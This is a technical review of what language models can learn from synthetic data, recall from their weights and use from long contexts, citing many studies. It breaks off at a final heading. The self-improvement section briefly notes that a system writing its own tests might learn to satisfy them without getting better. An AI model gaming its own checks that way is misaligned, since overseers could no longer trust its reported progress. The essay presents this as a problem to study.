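With Finzi and colleagues' values for language (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion), a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, roughly 3% of the text's information. The same formula gives only about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of small images, where most of the information is unpredictable pixel detail. These figures come from the area under the loss curve, which typically gave values several times higher than a stricter method in the researchers' comparisons.

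The theory behind epiplexity is also much weaker than the experiments might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which could be only a few dozen bits for a million bits of data. The evidence that computation can produce large amounts of learnable structure comes from trained networks. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. For example, a network that has learned how patterns collide under rule 54 may have learned nothing that helps with chess.

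### What a checker contributes

Suppose the model that lacks the day of birth now writes 28 biographies of each person, one for each possible day, and a clerk with access to the official register discards the 27 wrong ones. A successor trained on the remaining text learns the right day, although the model wrote every word. The clerk's choice of which biography to keep provides log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits about each person, all from the register.

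Li and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. Let X be what the developer wants the model to learn about, D the data, Z the trained model, and S an outside signal that affects training, such as the clerk's choices. Then

$$I(X;Z) \;\le\; I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D).$$

The last term is the information that the signal adds to what the data already contain. Li and colleagues call the training loop open if this term is positive, and closed if the model trains on its own output without such a signal. In repeated training, the previous model takes the place of D. The size of the term depends on how the clerk responds. If the model guessed one random day per person and the clerk only marked the guess right or wrong, the term would be about 0.22 bits per person instead of 4.8.

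This criterion explains why random sampling can be useful even though it carries no information about the world. Sampling supplies varied candidates, and the signal selects among them. In programming, the signal may come from running the code against tests. In tasks without a clear right answer, it may come from a fixed teacher model or fixed grading instructions.

The signal has to stay independent of the model in training. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model, which had to infer unstated requirements from a conversation and decide whether a reply met them, on its own earlier verdicts while keeping the replies the same. The judge accepted fewer replies in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although its individual criticisms still looked reasonable. The work is ongoing and they report no detailed figures, but it shows how a loop can drift when nothing outside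 it corrects the judge.

The criterion gives an upper limit, so an open loop may still fail to improve a model. Li and colleagues also claim that synthetic data improve a model only when the loop is open, which is too strong if "information" has its Shannon meaning. If a model's weights already contain the rules of chess, the result of any game follows from its moves, and a referee who announces the winner adds zero bits. A program that checks proofs also adds zero bits if the model already has the axioms and the rules of inference. In both cases, the checker contributes reliable computation instead.

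A model could benefit even from a loop that is closed by this definition. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers correctly only when it writes out every step could train a successor to give the final answers immediately. The successor would have no new information about arithmetic, but it could answer faster. The time-bounded measures of Finzi and colleagues can account for this gain, while the criterion of Li and colleagues fits facts that could have been otherwise, such as birth dates.

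### The case against self-improvement

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that models can't keep improving by training on their own output. They assume that each new model is trained only to match the distribution of its predecessor's output, and that nothing independent of the models determines whether a change is an improvement. Under these assumptions, the part of the new model's loss that training can reduce falls to zero only when its probabilities equal its predecessor's, so the best possible new model is an exact copy. Imperfect training will produce a model that differs from its predecessor, but nothing in the objective makes the difference an improvement.

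Few of the successful training loops satisfy these premises. Zenil and colleagues themselves exclude self-play, because the rules decide who wins, as well as proof search with a sound checker and code that has to run faster on a trusted benchmark. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers and distillation from a stronger teacher don't satisfy the premises either. The premises do fit a model that trains on its predecessor's unfiltered output, and they come close to fitting the drifting judge. They only partly fit a new web crawl full of machine-written text, since people choose much of what they post and still write their own text.

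Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops in a small experiment with 48 binary sequences, each produced by one of 11,250 simple programs. The learner started with eight digits of a sequence and received one more in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Sequences whose program the learner identified |
|---|---|---|
| the learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
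| the true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| the true sequence, at the position the learner was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions, the learner's chosen program agreed perfectly with the digits it had accepted, so internal consistency was no sign of accuracy. This result is hardly surprising, because fourteen true digits can in principle distinguish 16,384 programs, more than the list contained. The experiment illustrates the value of outside information, but it didn't include large language models and so provides little evidence about them.

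Another experiment in the same paper kept the evidence fixed and varied the amount of computation. The learner saw 16 digits and could consider increasingly long programs that might have produced them. With the largest search, averaging the predictions of all the programs that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy on the next 64 digits. A small transformer trained on the same 16 digits reached 54.4%. The searching learner had an advantage because its list of programs included the right one, but the gain from a larger search is consistent with the idea that computation makes existing information usable.

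Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is not near without what they call symbolic model synthesis, and their paper's subtitle makes the same claim about the singularity. This synthesis means building explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms and testing their consequences. A neural network that does this also counts, and they regard the frontier systems Fable and Astra as already including some of it. Their conclusion is therefore much narrower than the subtitle might suggest to a reader who takes "symbolic" in its usual sense.

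Their best remaining argument is that chess has a fixed way of deciding who won, but a system that improves itself across many fields would need better tests of its own work. If it designs those tests itself, it might learn to satisfy them without becoming more capable. This is a serious practical problem, but it isn't an information-theoretic barrier. A system that runs experiments or reads instruments receives new information even if no person takes part.

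### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, which can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Li and colleagues describe it as a process in which rare patterns appear too seldom in the generated data, errors reinforce themselves, and the range of outputs shrinks.

Sampling alone can cause it. Suppose one biography in a thousand mentions a certain rare occupation, and each model learns from a thousand biographies written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that the first batch leaves the occupation out. A successor that simply copies the frequencies in its data will then never mention it, and neither will any later model. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by V, the probability that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, then on average

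$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathbb{E}[V_t].$$

With a thousand samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations. Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so they may lose diversity faster or more slowly.

Collapse is worst when synthetic data gradually replace the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that keeping real data in the mix can reduce the damage. Zenil and colleagues show with a simple formula how little real data may be enough. If a share αₜ of the training data in generation t comes from the real distribution P and the rest from the current model Qₜ, then

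$$Q_t - P = (Q_0 - P)\prod_{s=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha_s).$$

If the share of real data falls each generation from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and it continues to shrink towards zero. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half the original error never goes away. The formula ignores sampling noise. With finite samples, the error is sure to vanish if the share falls slowly enough and the number of real examples per generation grows without limit. Developers can therefore use a large amount of synthetic data without collapse, provided they keep enough real data or have some other way to correct errors.

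### What computation alone can teach

A model can compute the consequences of information it already has. If its weights contain a person's employer and the location of that company's headquarters, and everyone works at headquarters, it can work out the city where the person works even if no text ever stated it. Proving a new theorem and finding a strong chess move that nobody has played are much harder cases of the same process. The results can be new to everyone, even though they follow from existing premises, but they are only as reliable as those premises and the reasoning. A model that has stored the wrong headquarters will derive the wrong city for every employee, and training on those answers will make it more confident without correcting the error.

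Computation can't reveal a fact that doesn't follow from the information a model already has. Examples are the missing day of birth, the result of an experiment nobody has run, and the contents of a document the model has never received. The model can list the possibilities and perhaps work out how likely each one is, but it can't find out which is true without an observation or a source.

Simulating known laws can teach a model general patterns, but many scientific questions also require measurements of a particular system. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The model had to predict so far ahead that a small initial error would have grown by a factor of about ten trillion. Predicting where one particular system will be then requires precise measurements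 of where it started, but the model received the starting state to only 10 bits per coordinate and predicted no better with it than without it. It did learn which states the system visits and roughly how often, a butterfly-shaped pattern that is hard to see from the equations.

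## Why do models fail to recall facts their weights contain?

Computation can help a model recall a fact that its weights contain, such as a birth date, but it can't supply one that the model never received. For example, a model may correctly complete an encyclopedia sentence about where the band Oasis played its first gig, but answer wrongly when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model has encoded the fact but fails to recall it. An ordinary test records only the wrong answer, so it can't distinguish this failure from a missing fact.

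### Testing encoding and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only a model's answers to tell whether it lacks a fact or has stored it but can't recall it, so their method also works for models whose weights are secret. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

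Two of the ten questions test encoding by showing the model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. One has the model continue the sentence, and the other asks for the bassist's name. Four test recall without the article. Two of these ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask for the band. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

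The researchers put every question to 13 models eight times with thinking and eight times without, which gave about 4.5 million responses. Thinking here means text that a model writes before its final answer. If g(q) is the share of right answers among the responses to question q that a grader could mark as right or wrong, then for a fact f

$$\text{encoded:}\;\; g(q) > \tfrac12 \text{ for some } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{known:}\;\; g(q) > \tfrac12 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f,$$

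where E_f contains the two encoding questions and Q_f the four recall questions. Encoding always has to show without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it has not stored.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded and known directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
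| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.6% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.7% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

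Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. The low accuracy on rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues found in older models may therefore come partly from poor recall. In small models, however, unencoded facts are still the larger problem.

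### What the encoding test can miss

The test may miss stored facts. A model that learned about Paterson from a newspaper might not be able to continue Wikipedia's sentence, and one that gives his name in three of eight attempts counts as not having encoded it. GPT-5-mini failed both encoding questions on about 3% of the facts but answered all four recall questions about them with thinking enabled. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have inferred these answers or that the test may have missed facts it had stored.

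The test can also overcount the facts a model knows. The text before the missing name has a median length of 100 words, which may narrow the possibilities enough for a good guess. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove answers that were easy to guess, but this filter probably missed some.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions, which ask for the item mentioned later in the article, for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but passed all four questions for only about 65%. A user who asks only direct questions will therefore see about half as many recall failures as the 65% figure suggests.

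Finally, models are more likely to store facts from Wikipedia than from most other sources. Developers are likely to give it priority in training data, and Calderon and colleagues chose it partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts. They also took the facts from the opening summaries of articles. The 95 to 98% figure therefore can't be extended to obscure facts in general, which a model may have seen too rarely or lacked the capacity to store.

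### Right answers that never appear

Another way to look for unexpressed knowledge is to read the numbers inside the network. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to judge from the network's internal state whether a proposed answer was right. The probe's training questions did not cover the facts in the test.

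For each question, they measured how often a method S scores a right answer above a wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs (right } a,\ \text{wrong } b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{\text{number of all such pairs}}.$$

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and the Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list had two right and four wrong answers, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples.

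For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Choosing the candidate answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

These results show that the internal state contains information that the model's answers don't express. But the probe learned from labeled examples and received the right answer as a candidate, so the model may not be able to use this information unaided. A probe can also rank the right answer first by luck, especially if there are few wrong candidates. And an answer with a low but nonzero probability can be missing from 1,000 samples by chance.

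### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail at the start of an answer. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy. Larger models made fewer errors, but the correct first token still fixed 40 to 50% of them in all but the three weakest models.

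If a model corrects its answer after being given the first token, that does not prove it had stored the fact, because the token itself carries information. A model that knows only that the 1900 Olympics took place in a large European city might guess Paris from the letter P. If the model had given the right first token a probability of one in a thousand, the token supplies about 10 bits.

To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer. They gave the model each question once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared tokens that the model had given about equal probability. If the first token only supplied information, the model should continue from either one with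 equal confidence. Four models were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that models can recognize a correct first token they were unlikely to produce, but the effect is fairly small.

Reasoning without a cue also recovered many of the same facts. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote out its reasoning, at least one of 16 answers was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors.

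First-token cueing can't fix errors in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Sok and colleagues also tried 36 possible first characters and used the model's own scores to choose among the resulting answers. This helped little, because the model was usually even more confident in its original wrong start.

### The reversal curse

Recall can also depend on which part of a fact came first in training. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that Berglund's team paired names and descriptions at random so that the model couldn't have seen the facts in pretraining. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

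When the name came before the description in training, the model gave the right description for 50.0% of the names but never gave the right name for a description. It assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. When the description came first, accuracy was 96.7% in the trained direction and 0.1% in reverse. Models could answer in either direction when the sentence was in their context.

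Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. This test is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

The missing direction isn't due to missing information. Mutual information is symmetric, so a sentence that links a name to a film says as much about the name as about the film. But training on next tokens teaches the network to predict the film from the name. To go the other way, it would in effect have to calculate

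$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{film}) = \frac{p(\text{film} \mid \text{name})\; p(\text{name})}{\sum_{n} p(\text{film} \mid n)\; p(n)},$$

where the sum runs over every name it has learned. Ordinary training doesn't require this calculation.

Other training methods reduce the problem, which supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

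WikiProfile suggests that newer models often store a fact but can't recall it in reverse. GPT-5 directly recalled 74% of its encoded facts on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the facts in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

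The multiple-choice result doesn't fully establish this. If the options include Oasis, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk in the direction it learned, without using the reverse link. The real facts in WikiProfile may also have appeared in both orders during pretraining, unlike the invented ones. The two studies are therefore compatible. A network may store a fact in a form that lets it check a proposed name but not find one.

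### How thinking helps without new information

If a model has no search tool, everything it writes while thinking comes from its weights, the question and random sampling. By the data processing inequality, thinking can therefore make an answer more informative only if the weights contain information that a direct answer doesn't use.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined how thinking helps models recall facts, using models in which it can be switched on or off. The researchers first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about people and things. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching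 thinking on. The model apparently uses the additional tokens for computation that doesn't fit into a single pass through its layers. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler became less helpful beyond about 2,000 tokens, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

The content of the text matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from this text, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It again named Birendra, but when given filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. Writing down related facts probably helps because it recreates a context like the one in which the model learned the answer. WikiProfile's encoding questions provide such a context, so the model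 doesn't have to write it.

Recalling related facts can also mislead a model if some of them are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking text were correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a gap remained between different attempts at the same question.

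*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason don't, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) attributes such gains to reinforcing correct answers that the model rarely produces without this training. Such training may therefore not help models recall facts that they never produce in 1,000 attempts.

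### What a wrong answer says about the weights

A wrong answer makes it more likely that a fact is absent from the model's weights, but often not by much. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed at least one of the four recall questions for about 35% of the facts it had encoded and nearly all of those it had not. Such a failure therefore multiplies the odds that the fact is absent by less than three, which is about 1.5 bits of evidence. Since only 4.8% of the facts were not encoded, the probability of absence rises from 4.8% to about 12%. If the model also fails with thinking, the probability is about 25%.

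Small models more often fail to recall a fact because they never encoded it. The Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, for example, had encoded only about 14% of the facts it failed to recall directly. Large models may also fail mostly for this reason when the facts are much more obscure than those in Wikipedia.

To argue that a fact is absent from a model's weights, a tester would have to ask about it in both directions, let the model think before answering, and supply the surrounding text or a list of options. Failure under all these conditions would be much stronger evidence than failure in ordinary tests, though still not proof. This matters most for private or dangerous information, because a model that never states a detail in ordinary tests might still state it when someone supplies the right context.

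## How much of the text in front of it can a model use?

If a fact is in the context, a model doesn't need to recall it from its weights. The model still has to find the fact in the surrounding text, and may have to combine it with other facts to answer. There are proven limits on how much information can get through some of these steps, but models often fail well before they reach those limits.

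### One token carries at most 17 bits

A model writes one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so each token carries at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary's size, in bits. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives 16.97 bits, slightly more than the information in one birth date from the register of invented people. Writing out all million dates would take at least 945,000 tokens, however large the model. Ordinary prose would take several times as many, because most of its tokens carry only a few bits.

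The same limit applies to what a transformer can pass to its own later steps. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, but the last layer's result reaches the first layer only as the token the model chose. A chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers therefore has to go through written text, which carries at most 17 bits per token.

### Fixed states and growing memories

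A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every token it reads. When it produces a new token, each attention layer compares a query vector with all the keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query. The memory and computation this takes both grow with the length of the text. Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, avoid this growth by keeping a state of fixed size and updating it after each token.

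Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a fixed state limits copying. A state of m bits can take only 2ᵐ values, so a model that has to repeat a text from its state can produce at most 2ᵐ different copies. If the text consists of L tokens drawn evenly from D possibilities, then

$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \;\le\; \frac{2^m}{D^L}.$$

A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each additional token divides the chance of copying the text perfectly by 50,000.

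A transformer can copy text by finding an earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and writing the token that came next. This can fail only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice. In random text of L tokens, drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of that is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters and n = 5, it is less than 0.8%. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy this way, and that its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

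In experiments, transformers with about 160 million parameters needed a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. In another test, publicly released models had to find one person's number in a phone book included in the prompt. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

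The theorem doesn't explain all of these failures. The larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold the texts they failed to copy, so they had not learned to use the space well. The order of the input also mattered. In a related lookup task, Mamba did well when the search key came before the text, because it could then ignore everything that didn't match.

Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrid models, which add attention to a recurrent design, and developers have since released several. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Kimi Linear and Nemotron 3, on finding facts in long texts. Kimi Linear's instruction-tuned version scored 98.4% at 128,000 tokens, close to the best transformers in the comparison. Nemotron 3's base model dropped from 97.1% at 8,000 tokens to 77.0% at 128,000. A model with recurrent layers can therefore have nearly perfect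 recall, but a hybrid design doesn't guarantee it. The copying theorem doesn't limit a hybrid as a whole, because its attention layers store more as the text gets longer.

### Combining two facts in one layer

A text lists the mother of each of n people and then the profession of each possible mother. The question is what John's mother does for a living. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably if

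$$H(d+1)\,p \;<\; n\log_2 n,$$

where H is the number of attention heads (parts of the layer that each compute their own weighted average), d is the number of values in a head's output, and p is the number of bits per value.

The proof involves three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. A weighted average is one sum divided by another, so Xavier can reproduce the layer's output if Faye sends him the d sums over her part of the text and its total weight for each head. Her message is H(d+1)p bits long.

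Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to work for every possible mother. If there are n possible mothers and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists of the mothers' professions, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If the message is shorter, at least two lists look the same to Xavier, and he will answer some question about one of them incorrectly. The layer has the same problem. It can use John's name to find his mother, but only the next layer can use her name to find her profession.

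A layer with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value has a limit of 66,048 bits, which n log₂ n exceeds at about 5,300 people. Peng and colleagues also proved that the error rate, averaged over random lists and questions, is at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}.$$

For 10,000 people, this layer would give a wrong answer at least 17% of the time.

A model can avoid the limit by writing down an intermediate step. If it first writes "John's mother is Helen", the next lookup can start from Helen's name. Picking one name out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, which a single token can carry. For long chains of lookups, Peng and colleagues proved that the number of written steps a layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of n. But the constant in their proof is so small that, for this layer, the bound stays below one step until n reaches hundreds of millions.

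Real transformers have many layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't hold for more than one, because a second layer can use the name that the first one found. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach by treating each layer as a round of communication and using a longer chain of functions for a deeper network. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single state-space layer. These results imply that a network of fixed depth and width will fail on long enough chains, but they don't predict the length at which a particular released model fails.

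### How many tokens fit into one vector?

A token is a narrow output channel, but the vector that represents a token inside the model can hold much more. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, froze a language model's weights and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

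$$\frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| if every token is equally likely. For the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, with 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, this is about 1,931 tokens.

In practice, that model could reproduce up to 512 tokens of book text with at least 99% accuracy, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could reproduce up to 1,568. For random words, which the model can't predict from grammar or meaning, the figures were 316 and 792. The vector saved a similar number of bits on random words and on books despite the different lengths, so the limit depends on how uncertain the model is about the text. The small model's vector saved roughly 2,100 bits on book text, less than a tenth of the 32,768 bits it contains.

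These vectors are impractical for shortening a context because Kuratov and colleagues had to train a new one for every text. Systems that compress text with a trained encoder typically achieve no more than a tenfold reduction without loss. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), found that the frozen model that reconstructs the text limits how much fits. It also reports that models lose capability on other tasks when they work from such vectors, so a model that can repeat a text may not be able to use it.

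### When one vector has to find the right documents

Many search systems represent each document and each query by a single vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every possible set of k documents, some query can return exactly that set.

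They require every right document to score at least 2γ higher than every wrong one, with all vectors of length 1. Under this condition, queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries then don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes for n documents and d dimensions gives

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

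With a million documents and a margin of γ = 0.1, producing every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Web-scale systems usually keep fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so they can't produce every set of 1,000 with that margin. They may not need to, since users don't ask for every possible combination.

Weller and colleagues tested what is achievable by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without any text. For pairs, the required dimension was several times the lower bound. They extrapolated very far from small collections to estimate that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among about 250 million documents.

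They then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short documents, each describing what one person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two people do. The right answers all come from a group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. When the collection contained only those 46 people, the best model still put fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two.

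The theorem can't explain the failure on the small collection, because vectors fitted directly to the task solved it with only 12 dimensions, while the tested models had 1,024 to 4,096. Training an embedding model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents it ranked in the top ten only from almost zero to 2.8%. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the architecture.

Other methods did better on the test. BM25, an older method that matches words, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. Its score fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced the liked things in the small collection with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with the 46 descriptions in its context, but reading 50,000 descriptions for every search would be expensive.

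### How accuracy falls as the context grows

Yen and colleagues compared 30 models on three uses of a long context. Recall means finding a fact that the text states. State tracking means working out the result of many changes, such as where the balls are after someone repeatedly swaps the cups covering them. Pattern learning means predicting something from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games.

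The table shows how scores changed between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Recall is a percentage. The other scores are in standard deviations from the average over all models and lengths.

| Model | Recall | State tracking | Pattern learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 2.07 → 1.28 | 1.59 → 1.24 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, base | 99.8 → 98.8 | 0.65 → −0.20 | 0.83 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters, base | 95.9 → 98.1 | 0.46 → −0.20 | 0.44 → −0.01 |
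| The same Qwen3.5 model with thinking | 98.2 → 93.8 | 0.97 → −0.93 | −0.44 → −1.26 |
| Kimi Linear, instruction-tuned | 99.2 → 98.4 | −0.15 → −0.36 | 0.41 → −0.31 |
| Simple guessing | – | −0.16 → −0.40 | 0.13 → −0.04 |

Across models, performance on the two harder uses fell by as much as 80%. Yen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four other commercial models at 512,000 tokens, with 50 questions per task. These models were nearly perfect at recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guesses, such as assuming nothing had changed.

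Tests closer to everyday use also show a decline. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of invented answers rose from 42% to 54%.

The position of relevant information matters even in much shorter texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, became less accurate as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle.

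How well a model uses a long text depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions of the tasks.

### Do the theoretical limits explain the fall?

Training explains the decline in recall on long texts better than any theorem does. The recall score of the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 fell from 99.7% at 8,000 tokens to 54.0% at 128,000. Over the same range, the score of ProLong, a transformer of the same size from research on long-context training, fell only from 96.8% to 95.1%. A transformer of this size can therefore find facts in a text of 128,000 tokens if its training prepares it to.

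The theorems don't predict the decline in pattern learning either. More examples can't hurt an ideal predictor, which could ignore useless ones. Yen and colleagues found that models often settled on a wrong rule too early. In a task about market data, for example, the open model GPT-OSS-120B guessed from two examples that the answer was always the last number in a list, and it disregarded the rest of the text.

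Failures at state tracking are harder to explain. The cup task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. Fewer than 700 bits can record where all the balls are after any number of swaps, so memory size can't be the obstacle. But the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it, so a network with a fixed number of layers may need to write out intermediate steps to follow them.

Some of the results fit this explanation. In a task with piles of coins, models did much better on short texts when most changes added or removed a coin than when most swapped two piles. Additions and removals can be summed in any order, but the result of several swaps depends on their order. The Qwen3.5 model with thinking also tracked states better than its base version at 8,000 tokens, but worse at 128,000. It often started writing out every swap and used up its allowance of about 16,000 tokens before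 answering.

Performance stopped improving beyond about 16,000 tokens of thinking, and Yen and colleagues suggest that training aimed at reasoning may have weakened other long-context abilities. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from a context, found that higher reasoning effort helped more models on long contexts than on shorter ones. But the most robust model, GPT-5.1, still solved only 16.2% of tasks with contexts above 32,000 tokens. Long chains of dependent steps are an obstacle for transformers, but current measurements can't separate their effect from that of poor training.

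### What search tools and external memory change

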